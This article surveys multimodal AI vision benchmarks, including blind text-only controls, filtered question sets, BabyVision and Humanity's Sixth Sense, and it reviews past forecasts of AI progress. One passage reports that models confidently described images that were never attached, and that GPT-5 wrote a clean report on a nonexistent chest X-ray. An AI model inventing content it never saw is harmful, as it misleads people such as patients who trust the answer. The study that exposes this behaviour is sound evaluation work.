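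The text filter did not work well against newer models. When Asadi and colleagues gave them the 1,730 questions in the four-option format without the images, GPT-5.1 got 829 right (48%), Gemini 2.5 Pro 858 (50%) and Gemini 3 Pro 772 (45%), about twice what guessing would give. These models contain far more knowledge than the text-only models of 2024, and some of the questions may have been in their training data. Vals AI's runs use the four-option format, which leaves out the extra options and the screenshots, so they rely on this filter alone.

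MMMU-Pro's human scores are also only estimates, because Yue and colleagues reused the students' answers to the original questions instead of testing people again. The estimates for the ten-option format range from 73.0% to 85.4%.

### Splitting a score with a blind control

A blind score of 48% doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 knew 48% of the answers from the text, because some of its guesses were lucky. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers from the text alone and guesses the rest, with probability g of being right. Its blind score is then

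b = k + (1 − k)g, so k = (b − g)/(1 − g)

Applying the same formula to the score with images gives K, the share of questions the model can answer from the text and picture together. K − k is the share that depends on the picture, and (1 − K)g is the share of lucky guesses in the final score.

GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% without images in Asadi's tests and 83.2% with them in Vals AI's. With four options, g is 0.25:

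k = (0.479 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.306

K = (0.832 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.776

The picture therefore accounts for 0.776 − 0.306 = 47.0 points, and lucky guesses for 0.224 × 0.25 = 5.6 points. Chen and colleagues' results allow the same calculation for GPT-4 with vision on MMMU. The model scored 45.1% without images and 53.6% with them, and guessing alone would have scored 22.1%.

| Part of the score (points) | GPT-4 with vision, MMMU | GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro |
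|---|---|---|
| Text-only knowledge | 29.5 | 30.6 |
| Questions that need the picture | 10.9 | 47.0 |
| Lucky guesses | 13.2 | 5.6 |
| Total | 53.6 | 83.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement was on questions that need the picture, a much more favorable result for multimodal models than the blind scores alone suggest. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-5.1, because MMMU-Pro already excluded many of the questions that a model can answer from text. GPT-5.1's scores with and without images also come from different teams. Asadi and colleagues give 76.0% for the model with images, but that figure probably comes from a harder format.

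The 36-point gain on questions that need the picture isn't all due to better sight, either. If GPT-5.1 perceived a circuit diagram no better than GPT-4 did but solved the equations correctly, the whole gain would still appear in that row. A blind control can show that a model used the picture, but not whether it perceived it better than an older model.

Asadi and colleagues interpret their results more pessimistically. They point out that on every test they used, models' scores without images were larger than the gain from adding images. That is true, but the scores without images include lucky guesses, and random guessing alone averages 25% on a four-option test.

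They also removed every MMMU-Pro question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 428 of the 1,730. Chance explains much of this cut. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 58% of the questions, since 1 − 0.75³ = 0.58. On the remaining 428 questions, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 72.8% with the images. Both models had answered all of these questions incorrectly without the images, so these scores are strong evidence that the models use them.

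In microscopy, by contrast, GPT-5.1's score on a test with up to five options fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after the same cleaning. The cleaning keeps questions whose wording misleads the models, so scores can fall below chance, but seeing the images evidently did little to correct the models' mistakes.

The size of the text shortcut varies widely between tests:

- In *HumanVQA* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 93.5% with images to 55.2% without them.
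- On the hard questions in the Korean test *KMMMU*, Gemini 3 Flash fell from about 45% to 20%.
- In *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), a model without vision got 88% of the questions about motion illusions right, probably because the expected answer is nearly always that the still picture isn't moving.
- In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), by contrast, a model without the images passed only 4 of 522 tasks on all three attempts.

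GPT-5.1 generally did worse when it was told the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was left out without comment. A control test that removes the image and asks for a guess may therefore miss some of the shortcuts models use to answer without seeing the image.

### How much of the picture a model needs

A blind control removes the whole picture, so it can't distinguish a model that perceives fine detail from one that perceives only the general scene. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested for this difference in seven open models, mainly using POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a certain object is in a picture.

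They first noticed that randomly deleting three quarters of the image tokens lowered the scores of two of the models by only about 3 points. The small drop is not very surprising, because the vision encoder had already mixed information between patches. They therefore then altered the pictures themselves.

With the full picture, the models got 94% to 98% of the POPE questions right. With three quarters of it blacked out, they still got 76% to 81%. With no picture they got 50% to 57%, and guessing gives 50%. The models needed the picture, but a quarter of it preserved about 60% to 70% of their advantage over guessing.

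In another test, an image model replaced the object each question asked about with something unrelated, so the correct answer became no. The six models tested still answered yes in 27% to 63% of cases, probably because they relied on the rest of the scene, as when a baseball game suggests a glove. People could probably also identify many objects from a quarter of a scene, so the test with swapped objects is stronger evidence of careless perception than the one with covered pictures.

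The models also rarely chose "unknown" when Lan and colleagues added it as a possible answer and removed the image entirely. Six of the seven models never chose it, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time.

*Seeing without Looking* makes a good case that some popular tests measure only coarse vision. It doesn't show that the leading models rely as little on visual detail, because the largest model it tested had 32 billion parameters. POPE's questions are also simpler than MMMU's, where a circuit or a molecule often can't be inferred from its surroundings.

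### Keeping only the useful questions

One remedy is to discard the questions that no longer measure anything. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, started with 23,250 questions from 18 image tests and kept 7,262. They removed questions for three reasons:

- **No need for the picture.** Five models answered each question eight times without the image. The researchers removed 9,465 questions with an average accuracy above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions.
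- **Too easy.** Twelve models, from cheap to expensive, answered the remaining questions with the image. The researchers removed 4,954 that the models got right more than 90% of the time.
- **Faulty.** AI judges and then human experts reviewed suspicious questions. They removed 1,569 with wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording or unreliable scoring.

Only 15.7% of MMMU's questions remained after the filtering, the lowest share of any test. The five models averaged 51.2% on MMMU without images. The filtering lowered the average score with images from 72.9% to 40.3% on the expert-knowledge questions, which come from MMMU and MMMU-Pro, but only from 31.1% to 22.5% on the visual-logic questions.

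Removing questions that models get right necessarily lowers their scores, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how inflated the old scores were. The ranking of 27 models, which hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98), is more informative. Shortcuts and easy questions seem to have helped most models by similar amounts, so the old tests are still a fair guide to which model is better, even though they overstate how well the models see.

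The faulty questions made up 6.7% of the original pool. If the share is similar in MMMU-Pro, they could account for a large part of the errors Claude Fable 5.1 still makes at a score of 90.6%. The experts who reviewed GPT-4's errors on MMMU found a much lower rate, blaming the answer key for the equivalent of about 1% of all questions, but they reviewed only 150 errors.

Yuan and colleagues also ran five models at different levels of reasoning effort, which separates reasoning from sight better than comparing old and new models. Raising the effort from low to high increased the average score from 38.9% to 49.1% on science and mathematics, and from 53.9% to 60.1% on expert knowledge. The average for visual perception rose only from 59.2% to 60.7%. Each model kept the same vision encoder throughout, so an exam score can rise by several points without the model's sight changing.

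### A wider range of pictures

Removing shortcuts doesn't make the pictures more varied. MMMU's images are largely charts and diagrams, which most people photograph less often than food, pets and broken appliances. Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026) built *WorldBench* by listing 2,000 things a picture might show, from crabs and comedy shows to online shopping carts, and finding an image for each, preferring busy scenes to close-ups. They then wrote a four-option question about each image and revised it until at least one leading model got it wrong.

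Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.0%, the highest of 15 models. It had scored 88.2% on MMMU-Pro in Vals AI's runs, but part of the gap comes from how Yin and colleagues chose their questions. They tested most of the questions on four models, and if at least one of the four fails each question, their average can't exceed 75%. Yin and colleagues describe the questions as intuitive for people, but their main results don't include a human score for comparison.

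The scores by type of picture suggest that exams tend to use the kinds of picture models handle best. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.8% on documents, charts and tables, 62.0% on living things and 60.7% on objects. GPT-5.4 scored 64.5%, 55.5% and 53.8% on the same categories. This is weak evidence, because the researchers adjusted the difficulty of each question separately, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 did slightly better on objects than on documents.

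Still, WorldBench seems to measure a similar ability to MMMU and two other broad tests, since models' scores on it have an average correlation of 0.94 with their scores on those tests. Longer reasoning helped less consistently on WorldBench than on exam questions. A little reasoning improved GPT-5.4's scores on every type of picture, but more reasoning didn't raise them further on documents, academic images and living things, and sometimes lowered them.

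### Whether the cause of the gain matters

A score that combines sight with knowledge and reasoning is still useful. Someone who photographs a circuit and asks for the current wants the right number, whether a new model succeeds by reading the resistor's label more clearly or by making fewer mistakes in the algebra. Yue and colleagues designed MMMU to test perception, knowledge and reasoning together, so an improvement in any of them is an improvement in what the test is meant to measure. Scientific-image tasks and much professional work also combine the three.

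The reply is convincing for questions that need the picture, and the blind control suggests that these questions account for most of the gain since GPT-4. A model that combines a diagram with knowledge of electronics is more useful than one that only describes the diagram well, so the rise in MMMU scores is meaningful even though much of it came from reasoning.

But the reply doesn't cover cases where a model relies on knowledge instead of the picture. A model that answers from what is usual will go wrong when the picture shows something unusual, which is often why people ask about it. Asadi and colleagues also asked leading models 200 questions about images they hadn't attached. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. GPT-5 wrote a full report on a nonexistent chest X-ray and found nothing wrong, which a patient whose upload had failed could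 mistake for a real result.

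## Tests of everyday visual skills

College exams test a model's knowledge as well as its vision. In 2026 two groups of researchers built visual tests that need almost no education. BabyVision consists of puzzles like those in children's activity books, and by July the best models had nearly caught up with adults on it. Humanity's Sixth Sense tests whether a model can work out what an ordinary photo or video implies. In October the best models got little more than half of its tasks right, while people got 93.1%.

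### BabyVision

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) based the puzzles in *Baby Vision* on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. They chose about 100 example pictures, searched the web for similar ones, and discarded any that contained much text or required cultural knowledge. Two experts had to agree on the answer to each question. The final set has 388 questions of 22 types.

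In one puzzle, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the model has to match each item to its bin. In others, it has to identify a figure's shadow, find the piece that fills a gap in a pattern, or count the cubes in a stack when some are hidden. Only about a third of the questions are multiple-choice. If those have four options each, guessing would score about 9% on the whole test.

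Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in the first round of tests in January 2026, scored 49.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%, not much better than guessing.

| Type of puzzle (% correct) | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic patterns | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| Rotation patterns | 100 | 55.0 | 65.0 |
| Paper folding | 95.8 | 50.0 | 45.8 |
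| Mazes | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 |
| Counting stacked cubes | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 |
| Finding identical figures | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 |
| Connecting lines | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| All 22 types | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 |

The types average fewer than 18 questions each, so small differences within a row mean little. Still, neither model matched adults on any of the 22 types.

The comparison with children is less reliable. Twenty children at each of four ages, all from one school, had a 45-minute class period to answer a 20-question version. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 percentage points, or four questions, below the six-year-olds. It scored above the three-year-olds, so Chen and colleagues can't be quite right that three-year-olds solve these tasks "effortlessly", though most of the other models scored well below the three-year-olds.

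### What gets lost in words

Chen and colleagues describe four kinds of failure, each with an example from Gemini 3 Pro:

1. **Fine detail.** The model had to find the piece that fits a gap in a hexagonal structure. It described the pieces as having "shoulders" and "necks" and chose one with the wrong outline.
2. **Following a line.** In the puzzle with the bins, the model switched lines at a crossing and sent the plastic cup to the green bin instead of the blue one.
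3. **Imagining a solid object.** Asked how a structure looks from the side, the model worked out the height of each column in words and got the outline wrong.
4. **Finding the rule.** In a series of octagons with coloured segments, the model tracked where the brown segments moved and missed how the structure itself changed.

They trace all four to a "verbalization bottleneck". On this account, a model translates a picture into language before it reasons, so it loses anything language can't express. It would keep "a red car on a road" but lose the exact curve of an outline.

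GPT-5.2's scores partly support this explanation. It scored 54.9% on pattern puzzles, whose rules are often easy to state, and only 27.3% on telling similar shapes apart. But a model can still use the image vectors while it writes, and an encoder that had already dropped the detail would cause many of the same errors. The differences between models are also hard to explain by a limit that all current models share. On one small set of line-tracing puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero.

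A more direct check would be to repeat the experiment by Yang and colleagues using BabyVision. In that experiment, models answered from their own descriptions of the images, which hardly lowered accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. If accuracy fell sharply on BabyVision, the models must have been using visual information that they couldn't put into words.

Chen and colleagues also tried to teach the missing skills to Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares a group of answers to the same question. The model wrote ten answers to each of 1,400 new training puzzles of similar kinds. After about three days of training on eight graphics processors, its BabyVision score had risen from 13.1% to 17.9%, a gain of about 19 questions.

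Pattern completion improved most, from 23.3% to 45.0%. The score for following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. Chen and colleagues take this as support for their theory that reinforcement learning mainly encourages longer reasoning in words, which helps least with following a line. But the drop amounts to one question, so it shows at most that the training didn't help with this skill.

People usually solve such puzzles by drawing on them, and BabyVision-Gen lets models do the same. It adapts 280 of the questions so that an image generator can answer by circling an option or tracing a route. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored highest at 18.3%, followed by GPT-Image-1.5 at 9.8% and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit at 4.8%. None of the three solved any mazes or connected any pair of lines correctly.

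An AI judge marked the drawings by comparing them with a human solution. People also marked 280 of Nano Banana Pro's drawings and agreed with the judge on 96% of them. They accepted 75, or 26.8%, well above the reported average of 18.3%, so that average may slightly understate the model's performance. At either rate, drawing did not solve the problem in January 2026, since a generator has to locate the path before it can trace it.

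### From half right to nine tenths

BabyVision scores rose quickly after that. In July, Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, published results for models that could run Python on the pictures (Kimi, 2026). In August, Alibaba's Qwen team published results with and without code. The table lists these results beside Gemini 3 Pro's original score.

| Model | Without tools (%) | With code (%) |
|---|---|---|
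| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6 | – |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7 | – |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7 | 85.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 83.6 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 88.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 90.5 |

Both companies ran their own tests, but their figures look consistent with the earlier ones. Qwen reported 12.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, close to the 14.2% that Chen and colleagues measured for Opus 4.5.

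The two columns measure different things, because a program can do much of the work that models failed at in January. It can treat a maze as a grid of black and white pixels and search outward from the entrance until it reaches the exit. It can also subtract one drawing from another to find the difference. The model still has to recognize the kind of puzzle and check the result.

Kimi's other results suggest that Python helps most with pure picture puzzles. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 17% to 35% on ZeroBench, a set of deliberately hard visual puzzles, but only from 83.0% to 84.6% on MMMU-Pro. Fable 5's 90.5% therefore shows how often it can solve such a puzzle but is a poor measure of its basic visual skills. The model scored 57.2% on PerceptionBench, Moonshot's test of those skills.

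The scores without tools are more surprising. Chen and colleagues had expected that progress would probably require new architectures that keep visual information intact during reasoning. Yet Qwen3.8-27B more than doubled the score of Qwen3.6-27B with the same number of parameters and the architectural foundation of the older Qwen3.5. Increasing size alone had helped much less in the January tests, where going from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters raised Qwen3-VL's score only from 14.6% to 22.2%. The improvement evidently came from training, though Qwen hasn't explained what it changed.

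### Humanity's Sixth Sense

Scale AI, which tests AI models, and Elorian, the start-up behind Glimpse, designed Humanity's Sixth Sense to test inferences about what a picture doesn't show. The tasks include judging whether a car would fit between two parked ones, explaining why a person stops running after a bus, and working out a beaker's hidden label from the number series on neighbouring beakers. The test has 288 tasks with images and 234 with silent videos, which last from a few seconds to 28 minutes.

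Reviewers rejected tasks that could be solved with a sharp close-up, tasks that needed special expertise, and tasks on which people disagreed, leaving 522 of 3,466. This selection slightly inflates the human score of 93.1%, because the 20 people who took the test never saw the tasks that had divided the reviewers. But as *Humanity's Sixth Sense* describes the process, nobody picked tasks because models failed them, so the selection does not explain the models' low scores.

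Models answer in their own words, and an answer gets credit only if it includes every fact required for the task. Most tasks require one fact, and the rest require a little over two on average. In one video, a woman takes objects from other workers, checks them and hands them back. GPT-6 Astra once answered that she was inspecting the pieces but got no credit because it left out that she returned them. Each task is usually attempted three times, and its score is the share of attempts that get credit.

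Claude Opus 5 grades each answer against a human reference answer, without being shown the picture. The choice of judge makes little difference, since judges from OpenAI and Google matched Claude's grades on over 95% of answers and ranked five models in the same order.

Some reference answers are debatable. In one task, the question is whether two more books would fit on a shelf between a light blue book and the separator. Astra answered no, because the blue book almost touches the separator. The reference answer is yes, because pushing the leaning books upright would make room. But such cases can't explain much of the gap, since people gave the expected answer 93% of the time.

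GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% at its highest reasoning effort. Gemini 4 Argon later scored 55.4% on Scale Labs' leaderboard. Both scores have a margin of error of about four points, so the 1.8-point gap doesn't show that either model is better.

With the pictures and videos removed, Astra scored 6.6%. Most of the questions it got right had two possible answers, such as whether a rower passed in front of another boat or behind it. A few questions contained clues to the answer. One mentioned rescue workers clearing a muddy channel, and the model correctly guessed a flash flood. In this blind control, the model was instructed not to guess if it lacked information, so 6.6% may understate what it could get from the text. Even if the true figure were twice as high, most of Astra's score would depend on the pictures.

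### Videos, people and depth

Of the 25 models in the paper, 23 did worse on videos than on images, and the average gap across all 25 was 7.3 points. Frame sampling explains part of the gap. Astra scored 33.8% on the video tasks with 10 frames per video, 45.3% with 100 and 51.7% with 500. Three other models gained much less from the extra frames, and little of that gain came beyond 100 frames.

Social tasks, such as working out who is in charge or what someone wants, were the hardest kind for 21 of the 25 models. Models averaged 24.4% on them, compared with 34.1% on the other kinds. Three quarters of the social tasks use video, compared with 37% of the rest, but the 7.3-point drop on video tasks would account for only about 3 points of the roughly 10-point gap. Inferring intentions itself seems to be hard for models.

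The researchers had Claude Opus 5 assign a main cause to each of 8,573 wrong answers. It attributed 53% to perception, 41% to missing or misreading something the scene only implies, and 5% to faulty logic. The most common single causes were missing the decisive clue (21%) and misidentifying an object, person or role (20%). When at least five models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason.

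The split between failures of seeing and failures of inferring may be unreliable, because Opus 5 labelled each failure without access to the picture or the model's reasoning. It had only the question, the reference answer and the model's final answer, which averages 40 tokens for Astra. One task asks whether the "T" in a WAL-MART sign would land on a stop sign if it fell straight down. Astra answered yes, because the two line up in the photo. The answer would read the same whether Astra misjudged the depth or judged it correctly but failed to use it.

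If the labels are roughly right, they weaken the test's premise a little. The reviewers had removed tasks that depend purely on sight, but over half of the failures involved something visible, such as which way a person faces or how large an object is. A model that perceives images more accurately should therefore score noticeably higher, even if it is no better at drawing inferences from them.

### How much effort and tools help

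In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, raising reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest added about 11 points for GPT-6 Astra, 6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The abstract understates these gains by saying that scaling has left the tested ability behind. The gains weren't steady, though. On tasks about reconstructing past events, Astra lost 14 points at the second-highest setting, but that is seven tasks out of 50 and could easily be chance.

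Tools greatly improved some models' scores. The researchers ran models on 388 of the tasks inside Claude Code and Codex, which let Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, respectively, run code and inspect files. Claude Code raised Opus 5's score from 30.8% to 51.3% and Fable 5.1's from 41.2% to 57.7%. Codex raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 28.4% to 35.8% and Astra's from 54.4% to 59.3%. The Claude models used more than 42,000 reasoning tokens per task, compared with about 2,000 for Astra, so Astra might have gained more if it had used the tools more.

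Tools helped Astra work out why a man approaches a couple in a 20-minute silent film. In a single pass without tools, its answer described a woman peering through opera glasses, which was not in the film. With tools, it laid out one frame for every ten seconds of the first five minutes, found the right scene, enlarged it and identified that the woman had dropped her handkerchief.

Tools did not help with judging depth. Across the four setups, failures from a missed clue fell from 154 to 110, but failures from mistaking overlap in the picture for alignment in space went only from 102 to 101. Enlarging a flat picture adds no information about depth. In one task, a light bulb hangs above a bald man, and the question is where it would land. Opus 5 first answered correctly that it would fall behind him. With tools, it located the bulb by measuring pixel brightness, drew a vertical line down the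 image and concluded that the bulb would hit his head. It had noted that the bulb might hang half a metre behind him, but it relied on the measurement instead.

About half of the paper's authors work for Elorian. A test that shows other companies' models failing at intuitive seeing helps Elorian's sales, and the 25 models tested don't include Glimpse. The dataset is public, so others can check the questions. The results only partly support Elorian's case for returning to the image, since doing so fixed missed clues but not mistakes about depth.

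### Why the two tests disagree

Four models have scores on both tests. The table adds MMMU-Pro for comparison.

| Model (%) | BabyVision, with Python | Humanity's Sixth Sense, no tools | MMMU-Pro, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5 | 34.5 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9 | 30.0 | 84.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 25.5 | 83.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2 | 23.5 | 82.7 |

The models rank in the same order on BabyVision and Humanity's Sixth Sense, but this is weak evidence of a shared visual skill, because they also rank in that order on MMMU-Pro, and stronger models tend to do better on all tests. The gap between scores on the two visual tests is harder to explain. Access to Python accounts for only a little of it, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol, which with tools scored 88.9% on BabyVision and 35.8% on Humanity's Sixth Sense.

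Developers may have trained their models towards BabyVision. They had time to, since its questions had been public since January, while Humanity's Sixth Sense appeared only after most of the models it tested. Staff at Alibaba and Moonshot also co-wrote BabyVision. This doesn't prove anything improper, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had no staff on the paper, beat Moonshot's Kimi K3 in Moonshot's own table. When each test was new, the best model scored about 50% on it, so scores on Humanity's Sixth Sense may simply be where BabyVision scores were in January.

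Qwen's results give this explanation some support. All of the scores below are without tools.

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B (%) | Qwen3.8-27B (%) | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | 28.9 | 65.7 | 52% |
| MathVision (mathematics with figures) | 85.1 | 90.0 | 33% |
| CharXiv (scientific charts) | 78.4 | 83.7 | 25% |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 84.1 | 85.9 | 11% |
| ERQA (objects in three-dimensional space) | 62.5 | 65.5 | 8% |

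The model barely improved on everyday scenes or at judging where objects are, which suggests that its vision did not improve generally. There was plenty of room for improvement on ERQA, where Gemini 4 Argon scores far higher. Alibaba most likely trained the model on puzzles of roughly this kind. The much larger Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba calls its most capable flagship model, scored only 33.0% on Humanity's Sixth Sense.

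The other possible explanation is that the tests measure different skills, and there is good evidence for this too. Every BabyVision answer is in the picture, usually a clean drawing, and a program can often compute it from the pixels. No calculation on pixels reveals that a man stopped running because he saw that the bus had gone. Judging depth in a photo is similar. Both explanations are probably partly true, since training on flat puzzles should help least with skills those puzzles don't require.

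### Gains without a target

Scores on Humanity's Sixth Sense have been rising quickly as well, among models whose developers could hardly have trained for a test that didn't yet exist. These are the results for successive versions of several models, without tools:

| Model family | Scores, oldest version first (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 5, 5.5 | 23.5, 30.5, 44.6 |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 | 34.5, 40.8 |
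| GPT Sol 5.6, 6, 6.1 | 30.0, 31.2, 46.6 |
| GPT Luna 5.6, 6 | 21.6, 21.0 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 | 32.6, 31.9, 39.8, 41.6 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) 1.2, 1.3 | 24.5, 37.4 |

The margins of error are three to four points, so the small changes could be chance, but several of the gains are far too large for that. GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026, and by October the successor to its Sol version scored 16.6 points higher. Claude Opus gained 21 points over two updates, even though Opus 5.5 ran at a slightly lower effort setting than the earlier versions. Whatever the companies were training for, the models also improved on tasks that nobody had shown them, which is better evidence that everyday vision is improving than the larger rise on BabyVision. Such evidence will be harder to get again now that the questions are public.

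Experiments with new puzzles would separate the explanations for the gap. The simplest is to test the models on new examples of BabyVision's 22 puzzle types. If scores fell sharply, the models had learned the particular questions. If scores held up, the next step would be to test a type of puzzle that BabyVision lacks but that people find just as easy, such as judging which of two knots would come undone. A sharp fall on that test would mean that the models had learned little beyond the 22 types.

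The third experiment is to train a model on BabyVision-style puzzles and test it on Humanity's Sixth Sense before and after. If the model gets better at judging sizes and directions in photos, the two tests share a skill, and progress on BabyVision means more than the low scores on the other test suggest. Chen and colleagues have already done the training part with a small open model, on eight processors in three days.

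## How past forecasts fared and how to extrapolate from here

Others misjudged the pace of multimodal progress before BabyVision did. People have been forecasting it since at least 2021, and three of them made claims specific enough to check.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021), a year-by-year story, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* (2023) lists guesses by Hunter Jay, who worked in field robotics and was about 40% to 70% confident in each. The third forecast is an essay that Epoch AI published in early 2025 about the next generation of models.

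| Forecaster | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | In 2022 Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook each have a "gigantic" multimodal model about as large as GPT-3 | One to two years late |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | In 2026 an AI avatar can play video games with its user and chat about them | Missed as a common product |
| Jay, 2023 | In 2024 multimodal inputs are "significantly better" | True |
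| Jay, 2023 | In 2025 multimodal models "basically" let robots work "out of the box" | False |
| Jay, 2023 | In 2026 "Multimodal works great out of the box" | Partly true |
| Jay, 2023 | In 2026 realistic video is still limited to clips of under 60 seconds | Too cautious about quality |
| Jay, 2023 | In 2026 household, warehouse and factory robots start to be useful for some tasks | Too optimistic about homes |
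| Epoch AI, 2025 | New models typically take about 3×10²⁶ operations to train | Too high for most Claude models |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | "Sophisticated visual processing at low latencies" lags behind other skills | True |

### Right outcomes, wrong reasons

Kokotajlo expected large multimodal models too soon. The closest model in 2022 was DeepMind's Flamingo, which had less than half as many parameters as GPT-3. OpenAI and Google had large multimodal models by the end of 2023, and Meta had one by September 2024. Kokotajlo also expected multimodal pretraining to drive much of the early progress, but ChatGPT made its breakthrough with text alone.

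The story was more accurate about what came next. It predicted that developers in 2025 would lose interest in bigger models and instead make models "run longer" before answering, which is close to what happened with reasoning tokens. It also predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5×10²⁵ operations, and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B used 3.8×10²⁵. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* sums up the record as "He got it all right", then immediately lists several misses. That summary is too generous to the multimodal claims, though few people in 2021 got as close.

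The failed video-game prediction shows that a feasible capability may not arrive on time if nobody wants to pay for it. In Collier's (2026) interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo says that the cost of visual tokens hadn't occurred to him. At ten frames per second and 70 tokens per frame, an hour of play takes about 2.5 million tokens, roughly 200 times as many as a transcript of someone talking for an hour. Kokotajlo also doubts that playing Minecraft with users would bring OpenAI much extra revenue.

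Jay has publicly scored most of the list. Leaving out five debatable items, Jay counted 19 of 27 predictions for 2023 to 2025 (70%) as true or mostly true. This is at the top of the stated range, although Jay admits that some of the predictions were trivial. Jay was too optimistic about robots and calls reasoning models by far the biggest omission.

Jay's claim that multimodal models would work "great out of the box" in 2026 is harder to score. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) finds that GPT-6 Astra beats specialist systems by 10.7 points on detecting objects and 4.3 points on segmentation. In 2025, GPT-4o trailed the specialists by a wide margin on both. Progress on three-dimensional perception is less even. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of basic perception, eight models tested before Astra all failed the same 16% of the questions on every attempt, including 61.8% of the counting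 questions. Jay also expected the same model to handle text, images, video and sound, but OpenAI's strongest public model still takes only text and images.

An Epoch AI essay predicted that a tenfold increase in training compute would bring a jump at least as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If algorithms double in efficiency every five months, it reasoned, ten times the compute is worth 5 × log₂10 ≈ 17 months of algorithmic progress, and another ten months of progress would follow by the end of 2025. The essay predicted year-end scores of 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. The best scores were 40.7% and 80.9%.

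### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt launched a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of two language tests and two vision tests for 30 June of every year from 2022 to 2025.

Percentage points are a poor way to compare misses on different tests, because a gain of five points is harder at 90% than at 50%. A better scale is log-odds. For a score p, the log-odds are

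ln(p/(1 − p))

A score of 50% is 0 on this scale, 75% is 1.10 and 90% is 2.20. Each rise of 0.69 doubles the number of right answers per wrong answer. The last column shows how far the first year's results were from the forecasts.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Result (%) | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 12.7 | 50.3 | +1.94 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1 | 67.5 | +0.45 |
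| Something Something v2 (actions in short videos) | 73.0 | 75.3 | +0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos altered to mislead) | 70.4 | 66.6 | −0.18 |

The language results exceeded the forecasts by much more than the vision results did. Both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges, while both vision results fell inside them.

The MATH result depended heavily on timing. Google published Minerva, the model that raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, on the day the forecasts resolved. If they had resolved a day earlier, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. The MMLU result didn't depend on timing in this way. The vision tests measured specialist systems, and the photo test measured resistance to deliberate tricks. The contest therefore shows that people underestimated language models in 2022, but it provides little evidence about how fast a general model's vision would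 improve.

Evidence collected by Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, also suggests that progress in language surprised experts. AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, surveyed experts about when AI would reach various milestones. After the 2016 survey, language advanced faster than the experts expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly. In mid-2022, experts thought AI was still years from writing a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told the US Senate in 2023 that "I and many others have been surprised by the giant leap".

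Forecasts improved after earlier ones had proved wrong. Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022 for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the actual results fell at the 41st percentile of his MATH forecast and the 66th percentile of his MMLU forecast. The forecasting site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated MMLU performance. Their median forecast was about 72.5% when Steinhardt checked, but GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

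Steinhardt had written down the reasons for the forecasts, so those could be checked too. Steinhardt had expected only some of the listed sources of improvement to materialize, but most did. Steinhardt had also forgotten that larger models are usually trained on more data. Forecasters who list possible causes of progress tend to leave some out, which is a reason to also give some weight to the overall trend.

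### Computer use beat the forecast

By 2025, forecasters who followed AI closely no longer underestimated every test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores predictions by 421 people, most of them early in their careers and half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. These are the four tests with percentage scores:

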